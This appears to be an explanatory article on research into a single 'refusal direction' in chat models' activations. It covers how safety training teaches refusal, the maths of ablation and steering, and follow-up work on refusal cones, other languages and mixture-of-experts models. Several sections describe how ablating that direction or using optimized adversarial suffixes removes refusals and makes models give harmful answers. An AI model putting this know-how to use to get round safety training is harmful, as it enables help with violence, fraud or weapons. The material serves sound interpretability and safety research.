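# The single refusal direction in language models and what it implies about the depth of safety training

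## Refusal and directions in a model's activations

A chat model refuses when it declines a request instead of carrying it out. Developers train models to refuse mainly so that people cannot use them for help with things such as violence, fraud and weapons, though models also decline requests they cannot meet, such as a question with a missing part. Inside the model, a request is represented as long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers study to find what determines whether the model answers or refuses. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that one direction in the activations largely controls this outcome in 13 open chat models. The implications for safety training depend on how models learn to refuse, what a direction is, and how researchers count refusals.

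### How a chat model learns to refuse

Training starts with a base model, a network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute released the data and intermediate versions along with the finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model with 7 billion parameters, trained on about 6 trillion tokens. Three further stages turn it into a chat model. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to imitate sample replies. Preference optimization uses pairs of replies to the same request and makes the better reply in each pair more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely.

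Refusals enter this process largely as sample replies and make up a small part of it. The dataset CoCoNot contains requests that a model should decline for reasons ranging from danger to missing information. It supplies 10,957 of the 2.1 million supervised examples in the Olmo 3 recipe, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the recipe. Ettinger and colleagues also used two other safety sets, WildGuard and WildJailbreak, which added roughly 38,000 and 41,000 prompts after filtering. For Apertus, another open model, *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) lists 91,642 harmful prompts with refusals as the target, which account for 4.2% of the supervised training signal. The same mix includes about 36,000 harmless requests with ordinary answers, because a model whose safety data contains only refusals tends to refuse too much.

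A small amount of this data has a large effect. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at each training stage on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. That rate fell to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, rose again with preference optimization, and was 3.9% in the final model. The base model's safe answers were not all refusals, since a rambling, unhelpful continuation also counts as safe. Still, nearly all of the drop came during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learned to imitate sample replies.

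The behavior taught in safety training has changed somewhat. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) describe the older approach as training the model to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. They found this approach brittle when a request hides its purpose. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reinforcement stage so that the reward is the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for the reply's safety and one for its helpfulness. An unsafe reply gets no reward and a bare refusal gets little, so the model does best by helping as much as the rules allow. Many of the resulting replies partly refuse and partly answer.

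### From the request to the reply

Before a chat model receives a request, software wraps it in a template that marks the start of the user's turn, the end of that turn, and the start of the assistant's. The template tokens between the request and the reply are called post-instruction tokens. They are the same for every request, so they are a good place to compare requests.

The model turns each token into an activation, a list of several thousand numbers in models of the size that this research mostly uses. The activation then passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen or more. Leaving out some technical detail, Arditi and colleagues write the work of one layer on token i as two additions:

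x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Attn stands for attention, which brings in information from the token itself and from earlier tokens. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a block that processes each token's numbers separately. Both add their output to what is already there, so each token carries a running total, called the residual stream, through the layers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts over.

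Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at the third word of a request cannot reflect how the request ends. The post-instruction tokens are the first positions that come after the entire request, and the model begins its reply from the last of them. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) treat the activation just before the reply as the model's decision state. Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, whatever an early layer writes there remains available to later layers unless something cancels it. An experimenter who alters the stream at one layer therefore alters the input of every layer above.

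### Concepts as directions

An activation of d numbers is a point in a space of d dimensions, or an arrow from the origin to that point. A direction is a fixed mixture of the coordinates. According to the linear representation hypothesis, neural networks represent concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis's current wording to Elhage and colleagues in 2022, and the idea to older work on word vectors, in which "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes the idea by giving each concept its own vector and treating an activation as the sum of the vectors for all the concepts present, so one activation can represent many concepts at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives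 the example of a layer that represents "tallness", "pyramid", "peak" and perhaps "Matterhorn" together, with an activation that extends far along all four directions.

The hypothesis is false as a claim about every concept. Engels and colleagues, whom the survey cites, found the days of the week arranged in a circle inside two language models. The weaker claim, that some concepts are directions, is well supported, but Lee and colleagues object that almost nothing could refute it and that success with one concept in one model doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. They also recount a case where testing for a slightly different concept from the one the model used gave a misleading result. Nanda and colleagues studied a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Simple linear tests for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, which looked like evidence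 against a linear representation. The same tests reached 99% when the researchers tested for "my piece" or "your piece" instead, which showed that the model did represent the pieces linearly.

Directions are also messier in practice than the formal statement suggests. A direction can change from layer to layer, and two directions are rarely exactly orthogonal, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out, so a change along one may affect the other.

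### Finding, removing and adding a direction

The dot product of two vectors, a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …, is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. When r̂ is a vector of length 1, r̂·x is the component of x along r̂, meaning how far x extends in that direction. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so a cosine of 0.5 between two directions is a substantial overlap, even though the angle between them is 60 degrees.

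To find a candidate refusal direction, researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the activation at the same layer and the same template token each time, and subtract the averages. This is the difference in means:

r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

Dividing r by its length gives r̂. Ablation then sets the component along r̂ to zero, and steering adds a multiple α of the direction:

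ablation: x' = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

steering: x' = x + αr

In the ablation formula, r̂ᵀx is the dot product r̂·x. Multiplying that number by r̂ gives the part of x that lies along the direction, which the formula subtracts from x.

Suppose an activation had three numbers instead of thousands. The harmful requests average (4, 1, 2) and the harmless ones (1, 1, −2), so r = (3, 0, 4). The middle coordinate of r is 0 because it is the same in both averages. The length of r is √(9 + 16) = 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The harmful average has a component of 4 along r̂, and the harmless average has a component of −1.

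A new request with activation x = (5, 2, 0) has a component along r̂ of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3, much nearer to the harmful average. Its cosine similarity with r̂ is 3 divided by the length of x, or about 0.56. Ablation subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (1.8, 0, 2.4) from x and leaves (3.2, 2, −2.4), whose component along r̂ is zero. Adding r to x instead, with α = 1, gives (8, 2, 4) and raises the component from 3 to 8.

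Ablation sets a harmful request's component along r̂ to 0 and leaves everything at right angles to r̂ unchanged. The result still differs from the average harmless request, whose component is −1. Steering with α = 1, by contrast, moves the harmless average, (1, 1, −2), exactly onto the harmful average, (4, 1, 2). Comparing the size of α across models tells us little. Joad and colleagues, who first scale their direction to length 1, used α = 100 to induce refusal in Gemma 2 9B and 2.5 in Llama 3 8B.

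Ablation tests whether the component is necessary for refusal, by checking whether the model stops refusing without it, while steering tests whether the component is sufficient, by checking whether adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

### Counting refusals

Both tests are only as reliable as the count of refusals. The refusal rate usually means the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. The harmful compliance rate, often called the attack success rate in papers, is the share that it answers. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests.

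A low harmful compliance rate means little without the over-refusal rate. In an extreme case from *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), a model fine-tuned on refusals gave the same memorised reply, character for character, to all 200 test instructions, including harmless ones, yet it would look perfect on a safety benchmark. Ordinary training can cause a milder form of this problem. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, the instruction tuning that lowered harmful compliance also raised over-refusal.

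The simplest way to detect a refusal is to search the reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", but this flags some replies that aren't refusals and misses some that are. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a medical answer that opens with regret about the patient's discomfort and then offers advice, which a phrase search marks as a refusal. According to *PL-Guard* (2026), caveats and hedged answers can also be marked as refusals. *Refusal Steering* (2025) documents Chinese models that respond to politically sensitive questions by changing the subject, omitting information or giving an official narrative, all without a stock phrase. Phrase matching is also a poor fit for base models, which have not learned the standard wording. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measured the over-refusal of a Gemma base model at 0.4% with phrase matching and 3.2% with a safety classifier,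 whereas for the fine-tuned versions the classifier usually gave the lower figure. The choice of detector can therefore change the result of a comparison between stages of training.

Phrase matching also doesn't test whether the reply makes sense, so an intervention that made a model produce only gibberish would be scored as eliminating refusal completely. Arditi and colleagues therefore report a second score, which uses a classifier model, Llama Guard 2, to detect harmful content in the reply.

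Many recent papers use another language model to judge whether a reply is a refusal. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), the judge reads only the request and the reply, and labels the reply a refusal, compliance or unusable. Its labels agreed with a second judge's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance). Agreement with native speakers was 0.91 in Hindi but only 0.56 in Telugu. Joad and colleagues checked two detectors against three human annotators on 450 replies. On the 401 replies where the annotators agreed, phrase matching matched their label 90.0% of the time and the WildGuard classifier 96.3%. Over all 450, the classifier fell to 89.5%, largely because of replies that ask for clarification, or state a limit and then help a little.

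Errors of that size hardly matter when an intervention takes refusals from nearly all requests to nearly none, but they matter a good deal when the difference is a few points. Partial answers of the kind OpenAI now trains for will make such errors more common. *PL-Guard* labels these replies separately, as "partial refusal", while *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* counts a safe alternative as a refusal.

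### What a direction might stand for

Difference in means picks up whatever separates the two sets of requests. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in topic, they describe dangerous things, and the model is about to refuse them. Arditi and colleagues therefore use "refusal direction" to describe what the direction does, and allow that it could represent "harm", "danger", or something with no simple name.

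A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to break activations into components and rebuild them. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of numbers, called latents, nearly all of which are zero for any given input. Each latent has its own direction, and the decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the active latents. Researchers then work out what a latent represents from the texts that activate it most. Templeton and colleagues found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and increasing its value made the model write about the bridge. For refusal, the method can show whether a direction is a single component or a combination of many.

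The control for refusal might be compact because safety training, with its modest number of examples and stock replies, attached a simple switch to a model that it otherwise left alone. It might also be compact because the model combines many judgements about harm into one quantity just before it replies. Ablation would stop the refusals in both cases, so stopping them this way doesn't show whether the control is a shallow trigger or a compressed summary of principles that the model holds.

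## The experiment that found a single refusal direction

### Earlier work on Llama 2

The year before Arditi and colleagues tested 13 models, Nina Panickssery had already steered refusal in one, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. In the summer 2023 post *Red teaming language models via activation engineering*, Panickssery compared the model's activations on answers that declined a question with those on answers that addressed it. After subtracting the resulting "refusal vector", the model produced replies expressing sadness and a wish for more power instead of its usual reply that it is only an AI. Panickssery published sample replies but no count of refusals.

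Arditi and Obeso studied the same model in *Refusal mechanisms* in December 2023. They wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests that differed only in the object the user wanted to make, such as a bomb or a pie. They then stored the model's activations from a harmful request and copied some of them into its run on a harmless one. Copying the output of six attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention, at a single template token and double strength was enough to make the model refuse to explain how to make a pie, citing its ethical guidelines. Since the refusal was still about pies, Arditi and Obeso suggested that the model represents a task separately from its harmfulness. They also averaged the heads' contributions into one direction. Adding it caused refusals and subtracting it suppressed them, at least in the examples they published.

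Arditi wrote in a comment thread that disabling the six heads on a harmful request left the model refusing as strongly as before, so it must have had other ways to produce a refusal. The 2024 experiment intervenes on the residual stream instead. Every head writes to the stream, so an intervention there can affect the signal whichever head produced it.

*Representation Engineering* (2023), by Zou and colleagues, was another precursor. They found vectors that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with 90% accuracy in Vicuna-13B, and amplifying these vectors made the model refuse more. When a critic complained that the 2024 result was the same as this one, Arditi agreed that inducing refusal was not new, but considered the main result to be an intervention that consistently removes refusal and leaves the model coherent. Zou's group had demonstrated something similar in a code notebook,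 but only for one prompt on one model.

### The test on 13 models

Arditi and colleagues studied chat models from five families: Qwen (1.8, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters), Yi (6 and 34 billion), Gemma (2 and 7 billion), Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion) and Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion). They classify Qwen and Yi as aligned by fine-tuning and the rest by preference optimization, so the result doesn't depend on a single training method.

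For each model, Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and computed the difference between the two sets' mean activations at every layer and every post-instruction token. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens yields 160 candidate vectors. They used another 32 requests of each kind to choose one. They picked the vector whose ablation most reduced the odds that a reply to a harmful request would open with a typical refusal token, such as "I" or "Sorry". Adding the vector on harmless requests also had to push the model towards refusal, and ablating it on those requests had to leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. They excluded the last fifth of the layers because a direction found there might just represent the word "I", and removing it would then suppress that word rather than the decision to refuse.

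Arditi and colleagues ran the final test on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests that they had not used to select the direction. For the harmful requests, they ablated the direction at every layer and every token, including each token of the reply as the model generated it. For the harmless requests, they added the direction at every token, but only at the layer it came from.

The researchers gave each model a refusal score, the share of its replies that contained a stock refusal phrase, and a safety score, the share with no harmful content. Both scores fell steeply when they ablated the direction, so the models had moved from refusing to giving harmful answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests that they would normally answer.

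According to Arditi, setting the component to zero works so well because most harmless requests already have a component near zero along this direction, while harmful ones have a large positive component. Ablation therefore gives a harmful request roughly the same component as a harmless one. Arditi tentatively suggests that some features, such as the sentiment of a text, come in degrees and respond to pushes in both directions, whereas refusal behaves more like something that is on or off.

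The component along the refusal direction can also fall without anyone editing the activations. Some strings of text, called adversarial suffixes, make a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. Arditi and colleagues studied one such suffix in one model. The component stayed high across the words of the request, which the suffix couldn't affect because it comes after them. At the post-instruction tokens, the component was much lower than with no suffix or with a random suffix of the same length. This is a small but useful piece of evidence because it links the direction to a failure of refusal that the researchers didn't produce by editing activations.

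### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean here

The word "mediated" in the paper's title comes from causal analysis. A variable mediates an effect if the cause works by changing that variable, which then changes the outcome. Here the cause is a harmful request, the outcome is a refusal, and the proposed mediator is a single number, the component along r̂. Steering tests whether that number is sufficient for refusal, and ablation tests whether it is necessary.

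The evidence that adding the direction is enough to cause refusal is strong, within limits. Arditi and colleagues add the difference in means at its original length, so the change is about as large as the gap between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They add it at every token, which is why Arditi calls the intervention "fairly strong", though a weaker version would probably also work.

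It is harder to establish that the direction is necessary for refusal, meaning that the model never refuses without it. The experiment shows only that refusals became rare, for the requests and conditions tested, when the component along this direction was set to zero throughout the model. It can't rule out another route to refusal that those requests don't trigger.

Arditi and colleagues selected each vector because ablating it suppressed refusal, so that effect is unsurprising by itself. It is surprising that all 13 searches, each over a modest number of simple averages, found a vector that works, that these vectors also work on new requests, and that the same vectors can induce refusal. These results don't show that any of the vectors is unique. The researchers kept only the best candidate from each search, which leaves open whether the runner-up would have worked nearly as well or whether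 a different method would find a different direction that is equally effective. Later studies, including one by Joad and colleagues, reported several directions that control refusal.

Arditi and colleagues present the paper as an existence proof and acknowledge that their method of extracting the direction relies on heuristics and is probably not the best one. The two tests also don't establish what the direction represents. A signal for "this request is dangerous" or one for "decline this request" could pass both tests, because removing either might stop the refusal.

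### Side effects

An intervention that damaged the model in general would be weak evidence about refusal, so Arditi and colleagues tested the modified models on the standard benchmarks MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects), ARC (school science questions) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). Scores on all three barely changed. For instance, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen scored 76.5% on MMLU without its refusal direction and 77.2% with it.

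TruthfulQA was the exception. Its questions invite a popular but false answer, and scores fell slightly, by 1.0 to 3.5 points, in all five of the models that were the largest in their families. Arditi and colleagues point out that the benchmark covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, where a truthful answer can look a lot like a refusal. On that reading, the direction also has a small effect on answers that aren't outright refusals, perhaps by making the model resist a question's premise. They also report some odd answers when they asked a modified model about its own refusals.

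The four benchmarks are good evidence that the models kept their knowledge and most of their reasoning, but weaker evidence that nothing else changed. For example, none of them tests whether a model still judges a harmful act to be wrong. Arditi and colleagues also consider every measure of coherence they used to be flawed in some way.

### Llama 2 and its system prompt

Another Llama 2 result is the hardest to reconcile with the single-direction account. A system prompt is a set of instructions placed before the conversation, and Llama 2's default one is long and includes instructions to avoid harmful and unethical content. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The model complied with 79.9% of them without a system prompt, but only 22.6% with the default one.

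The gap was even wider in the largest Llama 2 model, which complied with 62.9% of requests without the system prompt and 4.4% with it. Qwen did not show this pattern. Its 7-billion-parameter version complied with 74.8% without a system prompt and 79.2% with its default prompt, a single sentence that doesn't mention safety.

Taken at face value, the Llama 2 figures contradict the claim that the direction is necessary for refusal, because the model still withheld a harmful answer more than three times out of four with the component set to zero. The figures are consistent with a narrower claim, that the direction is necessary for most of the refusals that training alone produces. With the default prompt in place, the model can refuse because it is following the prompt's instructions, much as it would answer in French if instructed to. That kind of refusal may not need the direction.

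Another possibility is that the default prompt changes how the model represents refusal, so that a direction found without the prompt misses part of the signal. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*. They used Llama 2's prompt with three other models, picked the direction separately for each pairing of model and prompt, and subtracted it instead of ablating it. Every model then complied with at least 65% of harmful requests. So a safety prompt doesn't always protect a model from this kind of intervention, but because the models and the intervention were different, we can't tell from this result what happened in Llama 2. Arditi and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

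To obey an instruction to avoid harmful content, a model must be able to tell which requests are harmful. The HarmBench figures don't show whether the modified Llama 2 still answered harmless requests under its default prompt. If it did, then it kept much of its ability to recognize harmful requests after ablation removed the refusal direction.

### Other languages

The 13-model test was in English. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated the requests into 13 other languages, including German, Russian, Thai and Yoruba, and tested newer Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Yi models on 572 harmful requests per language. Ablating the direction found in English made the models comply with far more harmful requests in every language. Directions found in German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90% in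 almost every language.

This makes it unlikely that the direction is tied to English refusal phrases. Wang and colleagues also compared the refusal directions for different languages and found them roughly parallel, so the models seem to use much the same signal in each language.

Yoruba was the outlier. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba before any intervention, against 1.9% in English. Adding the English refusal direction to Gemma 2 9B's activations cut its compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute weak refusals outside English to poor separation, meaning activations on harmful and harmless requests overlap more than in English. But their measure of separation doesn't fit this explanation very well. In Llama 3.1 8B, it is higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German (0.22), even though the model complied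 with only 3.5% of harmful requests in German.

Yoruba was also the only language in the study with very few digital resources. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik, and repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5 14B. The table gives the harmful compliance rates Ivanova measured.

| Language | No intervention | English direction ablated | Language's own direction ablated |
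|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 72.2% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 92.0% |

In Bashkir and Tajik the model complied so often to begin with that the raw rates can mislead. Ivanova therefore computes the share of the remaining room that an intervention fills, where c is the compliance rate:

Δ = (c after − c before) / (1 − c before)

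Ablating the English direction raised compliance in Bashkir from 0.879 to 0.977. As a share of the largest possible increase, this is (0.977 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879), or about 0.81, which is a large effect. The Bashkir direction scores −1.30 in Bashkir because compliance fell when Ivanova ablated it, and the Tajik direction scores exactly 0 in Tajik. Ivanova concludes that directions from languages where the model rarely refuses don't reliably control refusal in any language.

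The Tajik direction probably has some connection to refusal, since ablating it raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian (a Δ of 0.63) and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English.

The failures may also come more from the method than from the model. Difference in means can pick up a refusal signal only if the model refuses one set of requests and not the other, and in Bashkir it refused about one harmful request in eight. The English direction removed most of those few refusals, which suggests that they depend on the same signal as refusals in English. Layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the directions, may also be the wrong layer to use. The Bashkir direction there is almost at right angles to the English one, but the two are most alike around layers 35 to 40. These results come from one model and from machine translations that Ivanova could check only through knowledge of related languages.

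Adding the English direction restored some refusals, reducing compliance to 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. This suggests that the model could still refuse in the weaker languages, but the requests often failed to trigger the refusal signal. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Minionese*, using 18 languages and three models. In languages such as Turkish and Hindi, the activations often still indicated that a request was harmful but did not extend far enough along the refusal direction to produce a refusal.

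### Models outside the test

All 13 of the original models are dense, so every token passes through the whole network. Many newer models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many alternative MLP blocks and a router sends each token through a few of them. This could have spread the refusal signal among these blocks. Marbut and colleagues tested three such models, GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE, and found that subtracting one direction produced harmful compliance rates of 65% to 95%. They used GPT-4o to judge the replies and counted incoherent ones separately, so gibberish doesn't explain these rates.

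GPT-OSS 20B is a disputed case, however, because *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that no single direction removes refusal from it. Ablating a direction taken from the end of the prompt reversed only 4% of refusals on a varied set of new requests. Ablating another direction, averaged over the model's chain of thought, removed 88% of refusals but made the output incoherent. The two studies used different requests, and one subtracted a vector at a tuned location while the other used ablation. GPT-OSS also reasons before it answers, which none of the 13 original models was built to do, so its refusals may be determined at more than one point.

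The most important gap is the largest proprietary models, because the experiment needs access to a model's activations and outsiders don't have it for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to such models or to future ones. The method worked at both 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters, so size made no obvious difference within their sample. But those models came out before OpenAI described its training for partial answers, and a single on/off signal might not describe a model as well if it often helps with part of a request.

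## How many directions refusal has

Arditi and colleagues' claim that a single direction mediates refusal can mean three things. The narrowest is that changing one direction is enough to stop or cause refusals, which the experiment on 13 models supports. A stronger reading is that the model encodes whether to refuse as a single number, and nothing else in the activation affects the outcome. The third is that every refusal comes about by the same route through the network. Neither of the last two follows from that experiment.

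### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of by averaging activations. They started from a random direction and adjusted it until adding it caused refusals, ablating it stopped them, and ablating it on harmless requests left the replies unchanged.

In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, removing the optimized directions stopped refusals about as well as removing the difference in means, and it harmed other performance less. Gemma 2 9B's TruthfulQA score, for example, fell from 61.1 to 52.8 when the difference in means was removed, but only to 56.7 when the optimized direction was removed. Across seven models, the drop was about 40% smaller on average with the optimized direction. The difference in means therefore seems to include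 some components that refusal doesn't need.

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole sets of directions. They looked for basis directions b₁, …, bₙ, all at right angles to one another, such that every mixture

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero,

controls refusal. Such a set is a concept cone. With two basis directions it is a quarter of a plane, and with three it is the corner of a room. To test a cone, they drew 256 directions from it at random and ablated them one at a time.

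They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model, but as the dimension rose, more of the directions drawn at random from the cones worked poorly. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped sharply beyond four dimensions. Larger models supported cones with more dimensions. For example, Qwen 2.5 14B, whose activations have 5,120 numbers, supported more than the 1.5-billion-parameter version, whose activations have 1,536.

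Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that models encode refusal in multidimensional cones instead of a single direction. But a cone can appear even when refusal depends on a single quantity. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, a and b, and the model refuses whenever a + b exceeds 1. A harmful request has a = b = 1 and a harmless one has a = b = 0. Removing the a direction, the b direction or any direction between them from the harmful request's activation lowers the sum to 1 or less, so the model stops refusing. These directions form a cone, although refusal depends only on the sum.

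Now ablate a direction at an angle θ to the a axis, r̂ = (cos θ, sin θ). The harmful request has a component of cos θ + sin θ along it, so ablation leaves

a = 1 − (cos θ + sin θ) cos θ

b = 1 − (cos θ + sin θ) sin θ

a + b = 2 − (cos θ + sin θ)² = 1 − sin 2θ

For every θ from 0° to 90°, sin 2θ lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 1 and the model doesn't refuse. Steering works across the same range because adding 1.5r̂ to the harmless request gives a sum of at least 1.5, so the model refuses. The whole region between the two axes is therefore a two-dimensional concept cone, even though the model decides by a single sum. If there are five coordinates, all equal to 1 for a harmful request, and the model refuses when their sum exceeds 4, the same arithmetic gives a five-dimensional cone.

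The original direction isn't unique, since the cone contains many others that also control refusal, some of them at right angles to each other. The decision to refuse could still have only one dimension, though.

If the threshold in the toy case is 0.5 instead of 1, ablation works only when sin 2θ is at least 0.5, which holds for angles from 15° to 75°. Directions near the edges fail first. Wollschläger and colleagues likewise report that in real models the basis directions, which form the edges of the cone, tend to degrade first.

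They also tested whether different directions have different effects. For each request, they tried several directions from Gemma 2 2B's four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective one. When the number of tries was small, this produced more harmful answers than the same number of random retries with one direction. But a single sum could also produce this pattern. If some harmful requests have a large a and a small b, and others the reverse, the best direction to ablate will differ between requests.

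The opposite case, with one effective direction and two routes, arises if the model refuses whenever either a or b exceeds 0.5. Each coordinate can then cause a refusal by itself. Ablating a leaves b at 1, so the model still refuses. But the difference in means points from (0, 0) to (1, 1), halfway between the axes, and ablating it sets both coordinates to zero. An experimenter who tried only that direction would see refusals disappear and might wrongly conclude that there was only one route.

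### Orthogonal directions and independent ones

The basis directions of a cone are at right angles, which might suggest that they work separately. At the moment of ablation they do. If r and v are at right angles and v has length 1, removing v from an activation x leaves the component along r as it was:

r·(x − vvᵀx) = r·x

The guarantee holds only until the next layer, which computes its output from the altered activation. Suppose an early layer writes v into the residual stream and a later MLP writes r when v is present. Ablating v then prevents the MLP from writing r.

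Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction. They found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means, and ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers. By construction, the new direction has the same average component on harmful and harmless requests at the layer and token where they computed the difference in means, so comparing averages there could not have found it.

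They therefore proposed a stricter test called representational independence. Two directions u and v pass if, at every layer, ablating either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged:

cos(x, u) = cos(x with v ablated, u)

cos(x, v) = cos(x with u ablated, v)

They searched for refusal directions that nearly meet this condition with the difference in means and with every direction already found, and they found several. Each stops more refusals than a random direction, although the later ones are progressively weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together led to more harmful answers, and ablating four or more had a larger effect than ablating the original direction. Ablating several differences in means from different layers did not produce a similar increase.

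This is good evidence against the strictest claim about representation, that the component along the original direction alone determines whether the model refuses. Ablating one of the independent directions stops some refusals but leaves that component almost unchanged, at least at the last token before the reply, where the researchers measured it. A large component along the original direction is therefore not always enough to produce a refusal.

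Wollschläger and colleagues also conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal, but the evidence for that is weaker. Independent directions can contribute to a single sum. In the toy case with one sum, ablating a leaves b at 1, and ablating both lowers the sum more than ablating either alone. (Cosine similarity also depends on the length of the activation, but in a real model thousands of other coordinates keep that length nearly constant.) If each mechanism could produce a refusal by itself, ablating only one would not prevent refusal, as in the either-or case. Ablating a single independent direction did stop some refusals, so whatever remained was not enough to refuse those requests.

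The researchers acknowledge that their search may have missed mechanisms that differ more from the original direction. The search needed examples of the desired replies, and they generated these with the original direction, so every new direction had to imitate its effects.

Optimization may also find directions that affect refusal when an experimenter changes them but that the model never uses. Wollschläger and colleagues checked this by optimizing adversarial suffixes to suppress the first independent direction. The suffixes succeeded, and the model gave harmful answers 36% of the time, about as often as when they ablated that direction. Text alone can therefore change the model's activations along this direction, although these suffixes are very unlike ordinary requests.

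### Eleven kinds of refusal

Harmfulness is only one reason models refuse requests. Joad and colleagues compared 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Seven kinds concern safety or content policy: two general sets of harmful requests, hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. The other four concern requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat the model as a person.

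Each direction is the difference in means between 32 requests of one kind and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. If every direction consisted of a shared part and a separate part at right angles to all the others, a cosine of 0.5 would mean that the shared part made up half of the squared length. But the overlap is uneven. Five of the content-policy directions have cosines of 0.73 to 0.92 with one another, while the direction for harmless requests that sound dangerous is nearly at right angles to the one for incomplete requests (−0.06).

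Directions computed from separate samples of the same kind of refusal had average cosines of 0.97 or more, so small samples don't explain these differences. Topic doesn't fully explain them either. Each kind of refusal covered many subjects, and Joad and colleagues also rewrote requests to invite a different kind of refusal on the same subject. When they rewrote harmful requests as ones beyond the model's abilities and steered with the resulting direction, 26 of 50 refusals cited the model's limitations, up from 6. Two of the six kinds of rewriting had no such effect.

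The differences between the directions seemed to disappear when they were used for steering. Joad and colleagues used a test set on which the unmodified models refused half of the requests they should refuse and half of those they should answer. At the main steering strength tested on Gemma, every direction raised both refusal rates to at least 92%. They describe this as a single control knob because more refusal came with more over-refusal whichever direction they used.

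The directions' similar results are partly a ceiling effect, since directions can hardly differ when all of them make the model refuse nearly everything. At a lower strength (α = 60 instead of 100), the hate-speech direction produced refusal and over-refusal rates of 100%. The direction for incomplete requests had a much better trade-off, with 94% refusal and only 47% over-refusal. The appendix acknowledges that the directions differ at moderate strength.

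The directions also changed the reasons the models gave for refusing. When Gemma was steered with the direction for requests that treat it as a person, it cited its limitations as an AI in every refusal. Most of the content-policy directions made it cite harm or ethics instead. The pattern was less clear in other models. Llama and Qwen most often cited safety when steered with the same "person" direction.

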